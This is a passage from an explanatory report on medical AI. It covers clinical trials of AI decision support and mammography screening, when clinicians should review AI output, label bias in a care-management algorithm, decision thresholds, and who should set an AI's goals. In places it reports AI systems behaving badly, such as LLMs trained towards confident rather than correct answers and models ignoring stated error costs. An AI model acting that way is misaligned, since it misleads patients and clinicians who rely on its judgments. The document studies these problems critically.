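The largest trial of an LLM in routine primary care so far took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The trial included 103 clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave 52 of them, chosen at random, a tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o.

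AI Consult reverses the usual arrangement by having the software check the clinician. It reads what the officer types into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The officer can read its suggestions and decide whether to follow them.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher in that group. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been in their notes rather than in their care.

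The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the group with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher).

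The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while in another 90 did and 585 did not. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have treatment failures anyway, the raw percentages would partly reflect where people went for care. The adjusted estimate is therefore better, and it is compatible with either a useful benefit or no benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only offers advice.

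In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without treatment, so improving their treatment plans may not change what happens to them. Hospitalisation and death are so rare in these clinics that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on either.

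The officers also ignored much of the tool's good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions were clinically unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

In these clinics, relying on the AI too little was probably a bigger problem than relying on it too much. Some officers may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as knowing that a patient couldn't afford a test, but this is unlikely to explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions. Agweyu and colleagues report that an almost identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). The tool's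 advice was evidently useful when officers took it.

The Kenyan trial tests whether AI Consult improves clinicians' work. Because every patient saw an officer, it can't show whether clinicians improve on what the software would do alone. To measure the value of oversight directly, a trial would have to compare AI with and without a clinician's review.

### How many radiologists should read a mammogram?

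Sweden's mammography trial comes closer to that comparison because it reduced human checking. In one group, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those with low or intermediate scores, while two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

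Sánchez summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening with the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues published the final results, covering about 106,000 women, in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Women in the software group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance.

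This is good evidence that many mammograms don't need a second human reader if software chooses which ones do. It doesn't show that mammograms can go without a first human reader, because a radiologist still looked at every one, and the trial can't separate the radiologist's contribution from the software's. The trial also can't show whether the extra cancers were detected because of the risk scores, the decision support or the closer attention that high-risk mammograms received.

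Researchers can estimate how well software would perform alone by running it on mammograms that radiologists have already read. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of about 116,000 cases, the software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. But the software would have recalled 6.5% of the women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for the reader. Per 1,000 women, that is about 1.8 more cancers detected and 10 more recalls. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight is given to a missed cancer relative to an unnecessary recall.

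Radiologists and software can also work independently. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This method did better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It prevents radiologists from anchoring on the software in their first reading, but it saves them no work and gives them more cases to discuss.

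### Letting AI work without case-by-case review

Wu and colleagues expect health systems to shift clinicians from reviewing every AI output to auditing AI systems as a whole. They argue that continuous review of each case "is neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable" when AI produces many recommendations. The formula supports their argument when the AI is very accurate and clinicians rarely catch its mistakes. Devices that already screen for diabetic eye disease on their own are an extreme case, because a family doctor who overruled them would mostly add errors.

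Requiring review also disadvantages patients who have to wait for it. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical plan of doing nothing and found that it could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than any AI system they tested. If a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, advice with a known error rate may be safer than no advice. However, doing nothing is a weak comparison, because most of the patients in these cases already had a generalist doctor who would have done something.

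A largely nominal review can be worse than none, because a hospital that believes its doctors are checking 300 AI-written plans a day may see little need to audit them. If it admitted that nobody could check that many properly, it might spend the same hours examining 20 thoroughly.

The first objection is that the formula treats the AI's accuracy, *a*, as known. The first Epic sepsis model performed much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the recommendations, every model performed worse. A system that is right 99% of the time in testing might be right 90% of the time in a clinic whose doctors write their notes differently, and at 90% a clinician's review could easily be worthwhile.

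Audits can reveal such a drop only if they are large enough. Suppose an unsupervised system makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of cases, and a software update doubles the rate to 1%. A hospital that audits 1,000 cases from each period should expect about 5 serious mistakes before the update and 10 after it, but could easily see 7 in either period by chance. A clinician who sees every patient might notice the change sooner, particularly if the mistakes look alike, although the research on complacency gives reason to doubt this.

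Auditors also need an independent judgment to compare with the AI's. If doctors stop doing a task, fewer of them will remain good enough at it to say when the AI is wrong. An audit also comes too late to help a patient if the AI makes a serious mistake that a reviewer would have caught in time.

Having clinicians review only the difficult cases avoids part of this conflict. Suppose the AI is right in 792 of 800 easy cases and 158 of 200 difficult ones, or 950 of 1,000 overall, and can identify which cases are difficult. Suppose also that a clinician who reviews its advice keeps 98% of the correct advice and corrects 30% of the mistakes.

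| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Patients with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Review of all 1,000 cases | 15 | 19 | 946 |
| Review of the 200 difficult cases | 12.6 | 3.2 | 959 |

With the same clinician and the same AI, reviewing every case makes the results slightly worse, but reviewing only a fifth of them (200 cases) improves the results. The Swedish trial applied a similar idea to the second reader. The benefit depends on the AI flagging the cases it is most likely to get wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly across all cases, reviewing 200 would do as much harm per case as reviewing them all.

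Another AI might do some of the checking, though it can't examine the patient either. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's plan could reduce harmful errors, particularly when the final reviewer was a strong model and the models came from different companies. Review by another company's model worked better than self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. But some combinations did worse than the best model alone, so the formula applies to AI reviewers as well.

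Utah's prescription programme may become an early test of removing the clinician from individual decisions. Renewals are a reasonable place to start, since a professional has already chosen the medicine. The most worrying mistakes would probably be omissions, such as renewing a drug without noticing that the patient's kidneys have got worse. Doctors review every order at first, so the state can measure how often the chatbot is wrong before it works alone.

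High agreement between the doctors and the chatbot wouldn't be enough to justify that step, because the doctors may be approving renewals without looking closely. The state could find out by having doctors decide a random sample of requests before they see the chatbot's decision, then checking the patients' full records wherever the two disagree.

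## How does a medical algorithm get its goal, and how can a wrong goal harm patients?

A study that compares clinicians with AI needs a correct answer to score both against. In the diagnosis experiments, someone had already determined what was wrong with each patient. A hospital that builds or buys software may not have agreed on what the software should get right, and its clinicians can review every output without ever raising that question.

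### The choices that make up a goal

A design team sets the goal of a predictive algorithm through four choices. It chooses an outcome to predict, such as death from pneumonia, and a label to represent that outcome in the data, such as a death recorded before discharge. This label misses patients who die after going home. The team also chooses how heavily to penalise each kind of error during training and where to set the decision threshold.

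A team can make some of these choices without noticing. Common training methods penalise a prediction for being far from the label and give no extra weight to missing an ill patient. If the team never discusses how much a miss should count, it accepts that weighting by default.

Some choices are also much easier to change than others. A hospital can change a threshold in minutes if the vendor gives it access to the settings. Changing the outcome or the label requires training a new model, which a hospital that bought its software usually can't do.

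### A tool that predicted spending instead of illness

The best-known case of a wrong label comes from US programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying such tools to about 200 million people in the US each year.

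The researchers had data from a large academic hospital on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending the following year. If a patient's predicted spending was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

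Spending became the label through a series of reasonable steps. The programme was meant for the people who would benefit most from it. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Health has no single measure, but insurers record every dollar they spend, and sicker people generally cost more.

To test the tool, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and their blood tests showed more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

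The gap arose because spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less per year than spending on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to lower trust in the health system and to doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

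The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so a real replacement tool would probably not reach 46.5%.

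A second experiment shows how much a real tool could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, again excluding race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
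| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice the proportion of Black patients, and the patients it selected had more of the illness the programme was meant to manage. It was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same fault. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed only the label, using one that combined health with spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

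Like the sepsis labels, these figures include only what doctors have recorded. If Black patients have less access to care, more of their illness goes unrecorded. The true disparity may then be larger than the study found, and the new label may have removed less than 84% of it.

### What the doctors in the loop corrected

Doctors at the hospital helped select patients for the programme. They received information about patients above the 55th percentile and could take account of illness that the score understated. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black, so the doctors' judgment made little or no difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

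The doctors may not deserve all the blame, because administrative rules also affected who joined. They were in much the same position as the nurse with the sepsis alerts, because they judged one patient at a time and the hospital didn't ask them about anyone below the 55th percentile.

### Why accuracy hid the fault

A hospital checking this tool would naturally have compared predicted spending with actual spending. The tool would have passed, even on a check for racial bias, because Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

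Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, so even a perfect prediction of spending would have put them lower on the list.

A better forecast of spending can make the selection of patients worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future spending, one on all 150 available inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these high-need patients. It also selected more Black patients.

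In an invented example, two women have the same illnesses, but one lives beside a hospital and spent twice as much on care last year. She will probably spend more next year too, so including past spending improves the spending forecast, but it also ranks her higher although she is no sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models. Suppose an input raises the prediction of a proxy, such as spending, but once the other inputs are known, it is unrelated to the true outcome or related to it in the opposite direction. Leaving that input out then gives better predictions of the true outcome.

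The tool's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but the manufacturer had a reasonable defence for predicting spending. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. The tool would have suited a health system that openly wanted to find its most expensive future patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that even a health system that cared only about savings might do better to predict avoidable spending, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and spend more on things like primary care. Statistics can't determine how much weight to give savings relative to illness, which raises the question of who should decide.

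### When treatment makes a dangerous illness look safe

Replacing spending with a direct measure of health doesn't always fix a goal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 86% on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

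The pattern was real. Doctors knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and see a doctor earlier.

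The danger would have come from using the prediction to decide who went home. In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients and rank them among the safest. A hospital that followed the ranking would send them home, where their risk would be 20%.

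Caruana and colleagues say the researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma but decided against using them on patients because nobody could inspect the networks to see what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look low-risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could see the rule and change it.

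When Caruana's team later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team suspected that earlier or more aggressive care also explained these patterns.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define a general problem called *target specification bias*, in which the outcome that decision makers want to predict differs from the one that the labels represent. In medicine, clinicians often want to know what would happen to a patient under different care, but the records contain only what happened under the care she received. The doctors in the pneumonia project wanted to compare patients as if all of them would get the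 same treatment, but the hospitals had treated them differently.

Tal distinguishes this from more familiar faults. If a clerk enters a dead patient as alive, the data are wrong. If a laboratory test misses a disease, the label is wrong even though the clerk copied the result correctly. Spending can be a poor label for illness even when every bill is correct, because the two are different things. The pneumonia records had none of these faults. They included deaths, the outcome the doctors cared about, and as far as anyone knows the count was correct.

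That makes the bias hard to detect. Another 10,000 patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same low death rate among people with asthma, because doctors would have treated them the same way. Reproducing the pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out records. The researchers understood what was wrong only because they could read the rule and ask doctors about it. Tal concludes that designers need to write down what they want to hold equal between patients, then investigate how actual care differs from that.

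Tal describes the pneumonia doctors' target as the risk of death if everyone received the same care, but an admission decision also requires knowing how much hospital care would lower each patient's risk. For example, a frail man might have a 30% risk of dying if treated at home and 29% in hospital, while a younger woman with asthma might have risks of 12% and 2%. The man is at higher risk in either place, but admission lowers his risk by only one percentage point and hers by ten. Tal allows for this by saying that doctors may need a separate prediction for each treatment they are considering.

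No hospital can observe the same patient both at home and in intensive care. A randomised trial could estimate the difference for a group, but it would be unethical to send people with asthma home to find out how many would die. So designers usually have to estimate the missing outcome from records, using assumptions about why doctors treated some patients differently from others. Tal acknowledges that machine learning researchers have only begun to develop ways to report accuracy against this kind of target.

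A model can also change the records that people later use to judge it. If the hospital had sent asthma patients home, the resulting deaths would eventually have shown that the low scores were wrong. An error in the other direction can stay hidden. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will die even with intensive care, so doctors stop offering them that care. The patients die, and the model looks accurate, although some of them would have survived with treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) call such cases "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies."

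### How bad is a miss compared with a false alarm?

A doctor who has a perfectly accurate risk of 8% still has to decide whether to act on it. The answer depends on the harm of each possible mistake. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, which means acting on a patient who turns out to be well. Let *M* be the harm of a miss, which means leaving an ill patient untreated. If the patient's risk is *p*, acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected harm of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

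*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The doctor whose patient has an 8% risk should act if the threshold is 5% and wait if it is 20%.

*M* includes only harm that acting would have prevented, so the threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented two in ten, the threshold would be 5%.

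Clinicians can disagree widely about the right threshold for the same tool. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that a threshold of 10% is usually recommended, but that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

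Some developers avoid the disagreement by letting a computer find the threshold that maximises a statistical score. One such score, the Youden index, adds the share of ill patients the tool catches to the share of healthy patients it clears. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two shares as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They argue that the threshold should be chosen for medical reasons.

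*Net benefit* is a score for a decision rule that uses the threshold to compare the two kinds of error. It subtracts the rule's false alarms, weighted by their harm, from the cases it correctly finds:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. The last term, *t* / (1 − *t*), equals *F* / *M*, so at a threshold of 5% each false alarm cancels out one nineteenth of a correctly found case. Vickers and colleagues compare this term to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to work out her profit when she buys in euros and sells in dollars.

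In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. It is choosing between two tools that either raise an alert for a patient or do not. Tool A finds 45 of the ill patients and raises 155 false alarms. Tool B finds 35 and raises 55 false alarms.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 45 | 35 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 155 | 55 |
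| Correct decisions | 84% | 93% |
| Net benefit if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.0368 | 0.0321 |
| Net benefit if a miss is 4 times as bad | 0.0063 | 0.0213 |

For Tool A, the first net benefit is 0.045 − 0.155 × 1/19, or 0.0368. That is as good as finding about 37 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Tool B's is 0.0321, so Tool A is better. If a miss is only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correctly found case, and Tool B is clearly better.

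Tool A finds 10 more ill patients than Tool B but raises 100 more false alarms, so the two are equally good when a miss is exactly 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Given the same performance data, a hospital might well put the figure above 10 for sepsis, but it might choose a lower figure for a slow-growing cancer that requires a painful biopsy.

Accuracy alone would mislead the hospital here. It counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so Tool B scores higher whatever the illness. A third tool that never raised an alert would score higher than both, with 95% of its decisions correct, but it would miss every patient who has the illness.

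The AUC also doesn't show whether a threshold makes sense, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%, and he would probably decline a biopsy. A 10% threshold works as the clinicians who chose it intended only if the predicted risks are roughly accurate.

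Developers could also build the relative harms into the model's training instead of applying them afterwards through the threshold. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, suggest that training a model to maximise net benefit would sometimes serve patients better than training it to minimise unweighted error. They report some preliminary evidence for this and recommend more research into when it would help.

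### The goals of large language models

An LLM has no single label for illness and usually no visible threshold. Its developers first train it to predict text, then commonly train it further to produce answers like the ones people rated highly or preferred in comparisons. A high rating is a proxy for good advice. A rater can judge whether a reply about chest pain is clear, polite and medically plausible, but doesn't find out what happened to a patient who followed it. If raters prefer confident answers, the training can make the model more confident without making it right more often.

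A company or hospital can also shape the goal by placing standing instructions before every conversation. An instruction such as "if in doubt, advise the patient to seek urgent care" has much the same effect as lowering a threshold but, unlike a threshold, doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs respond sensibly when someone does give them a number. They used four models that anyone can download, two each from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They gave each model short descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset, listing details such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and had it classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low.

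All four models leaned heavily towards answering "high" when they were given no instruction about errors. The smaller Qwen model flagged 98% of the women who had diabetes or developed it, but also 72% of those who did not. The larger Llama model flagged 93% and 53%, respectively. Each model was therefore already trading misses against false alarms at a rate nobody had specified. Other systems may lean the opposite way. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases.

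The researchers then told the models how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 20 to 1 down to 1 to 20 and three equivalent wordings. Under the threshold rule, a model should become more likely to answer "high" as a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and more likely to answer "low" as a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both parts of this test. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased the sentence. In most of the failures, the model's answers depended mainly on the size of the number and shifted in the same direction whichever error the number described. With one wording, the larger Qwen model became less likely to answer "high" as misses were described as more serious.

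Liu and colleagues examined the numerical activity inside each model and could recover the patient's risk with about the same accuracy as standard statistical methods. They could also recover which error the instruction had described as worse. The models had both pieces of information but didn't reliably combine them when they answered.

The study used a single small dataset and four models from 2024, which had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. Current models are far more capable and may do much better, especially if they can work through the calculation. The test would be easy to repeat on a newer model, and the effect of rewording is a reason to use the exact instructions a hospital plans to give it. A doctor who reads "low risk" on her screen can't tell whether the model applied the hospital's ratio of 20 to 1.

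## Should clinicians be the ones who set the goal?

If a hospital sets its software to treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, someone has to choose that number. The doctors and nurses who use the software are the obvious candidates. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, made a similar argument in a December 2025 lecture. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system that hosted him, he proposed that the clinicians and researchers who use medical AI are responsible for building human values into it.

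Decision analysis, which researchers brought into medicine in the 1950s, separates the probability of each outcome from its *utility*, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be for a particular person. Clinicians normally judge the two together. A doctor usually knows much better than her patient how likely a drug is to cause nausea, but she doesn't necessarily know better how much nausea he should put up with for an extra month of life. Much of the disagreement about who should set goals is over how far expertise in probabilities carries over to utilities.

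### One boy and two letters

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe a 14-year-old boy whose height is at the 10th percentile for his age. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre, below the usual US cutoff of 10 but above the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. He has no known disease or mutation that would explain his height. Two years of daily injections might add a couple of centimetres or nothing. His doctor might worry about rare side effects, while the boy might think even a chance of 2 cm was worth the trouble. The insurer and the drug's manufacturer might each have different views of the treatment.

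The researchers gave GPT-4 the same facts in separate sessions. It wrote one letter as a hormone specialist, asking the insurer to approve treatment, and a reply as the insurer, refusing. Both letters appealed to clinical guidelines and to the fact that the boy's bones had matured to the level of a typical 15-year-old's. The doctor's letter used this as evidence that the time for treatment was running out, and the insurer's letter used it as evidence that the boy was growing normally.

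This demonstration used a single case, and the instructions partly determined the results. The researchers told GPT-4 to request treatment when it played the doctor. When it played the insurer, they asked only for a reply, and it refused without being told to.

Each letter makes a competent medical argument, and someone who read only one would see no sign that a different instruction would have produced the opposite argument. Whoever writes the instruction therefore has a great deal of influence. But the case doesn't show that the doctor's letter was the right one, and a real specialist might well advise the boy against treatment.

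### What clinicians know

Clinicians see what happens to people after the event that a dataset records. Suppose a developer is training a model to predict strokes. One patient recovers within a week and another never speaks again, but the dataset gives both the same label. A nurse who has worked on a stroke ward would object to that label and could explain which differences matter to patients and their families.

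She is a less reliable guide to how much they matter. The surgeon James Weinstein points out in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026) that AI doesn't know a patient's goals, fears, obligations or tolerance for risk. A clinician doesn't know them either until she asks, and on a design committee she has no particular patient to ask. She has to rely on her impression of what patients generally want, which comes from the patients she has met and what they felt able to tell her.

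Clinicians are more reliable when they say that a record doesn't mean what it appears to mean. In the pneumonia project, for example, doctors could explain why asthma looked safe in the data. Clinicians also know which entries in a record exist mainly to satisfy an insurer. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) cites a complaint by Abraham Verghese, a professor of medicine at Stanford, that electronic records became a tool for billing more than for patient care.

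Clinicians produce these records too, and they can share the blind spots in them. Nobody can recall the sepsis cases they failed to recognise, and the doctors in the programme that Obermeyer's team studied did little to correct its scores. Clinicians need to see the label and the data before they can object to them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists questions about any AI tool, including what the model predicted and how its developers defined the label.

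This argument for clinicians is the hardest to rebut, because patients, insurers and officials rarely know how a diagnosis gets into the record. It supports giving clinicians a say in choosing the label, together with analysts who can check the clinicians' explanations. It is little help in deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one extra case.

### Duty, money and blame

*How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the American Medical Informatics Association's description of a panel that Kohane moderated, starts from the premise that patients can reasonably assume their doctor's goals roughly match their own. They have less reason to assume this of a software vendor or an insurer, which also has to make money from the product or the policy.

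The worry is reasonable because so much money is involved. Kohane told an audience in 2025 that insurers could redirect billions of dollars by approving 3% fewer requests for care across the system. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report that patients and families are suing UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that the company used it in place of physicians to predict when care in rehabilitation units and nursing homes should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. Plaintiffs in a similar case against Humana say that software imposed a standard recovery time on people who needed longer.

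But doctors have financial interests as well. *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (Wachter, 2026) gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no warning signs of anything serious. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan at this stage, because it is expensive and more likely to find a harmless oddity than a useful answer. Software designed to protect the doctor from a lawsuit might recommend the scan anyway, as might software designed to increase the income of a hospital that charges for each service. Such conflicts of interest existed in medicine long before AI. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calls this a principal-agent problem, in which the person who makes a decision doesn't fully share the goals of the person it is for.

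A defender of clinicians can reply that their profession at least condemns this behaviour. A doctor who orders a needless scan for the money is breaking her profession's rules, while an insurer that looks for savings is doing part of its job. This reply has some force against deliberate profiteering but less against habit, because a doctor who has ordered early scans for twenty years may sincerely believe they are good care. If she chose the goal, the software would apply her habit to every patient in the hospital.

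Clinicians also answer for the result. If software misses a patient's sepsis, the family will probably want an explanation from the treating doctor, and it seems unfair to hold that doctor responsible for a goal she had no part in choosing. Yet fear of blame can distort the goal. A doctor is more likely to face a complaint about a missed cancer than about 50 unnecessary biopsies, so she has a personal reason to set the threshold for biopsy too low. And the few clinicians on a design committee will mostly not be the ones treating patients when the software fails. Fairness may require the people who set a goal to answer for it, whatever their profession, but it doesn't follow that those people should be clinicians.

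### When other patients need the same care

A doctor's duty is mainly to the patient in front of her, which is awkward when a goal affects the resources left for everyone else. Wachter imagines a new Alzheimer's drug that delays the disease by several months and costs $250,000 per patient per year. Software designed to recommend anything that might help the individual would always recommend the drug, and a conscientious doctor might too. If 4,000 people took it, it would cost $1 billion a year.

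Wachter thinks that optimising care for every individual would push the US towards bankruptcy. He also expects that if software favoured cost-effectiveness by default, Americans would soon be talking about "AI death panels". Medical training doesn't qualify anyone to decide between funding a drug and hiring a thousand extra teachers. In a country with public insurance, taxpayers and people waiting for other treatments, who aren't in the consulting room, also have a claim to be heard.

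Cheaper tools also ration care. A sepsis alert takes a nurse away from her other patients for ten minutes, so a threshold that suits patients with possible sepsis may be bad for another patient who needs help eating. The ratio of harms used to set the threshold ought to include the harm to that patient, but a team that thinks only about sepsis could easily overlook it.

Doctors do have practical experience of rationing, because they decide every day whom to see first. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane's experiment on such decisions, argues that the values behind them depend too much on context for a single gold standard to exist. As the sole expert, Kohane chose which patient should have priority in 200 pairs of simulated cases and compared his choices with those of three LLMs. Harvard Magazine reports that the models agreed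 with him much less often when the cases were ambiguous. After he gave them examples of his decisions to learn from, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his, but Claude's moved further away. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a clinician can have a settled view and still fail to get a model to follow it.

### Twenty-five doctors and twelve models

The advice to let clinicians decide is also incomplete if clinicians disagree. They proposed very different thresholds for the ovarian tumour model, and they also disagree on ethical questions. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured these disagreements in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, using a test called VALUEPRISM, and compared doctors with LLMs.

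The test has 50 written dilemmas, which an LLM drafted and physicians reviewed. Each offers two medically defensible choices that conflict over at least two of four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between people). In one case, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Keeping the patient there serves beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

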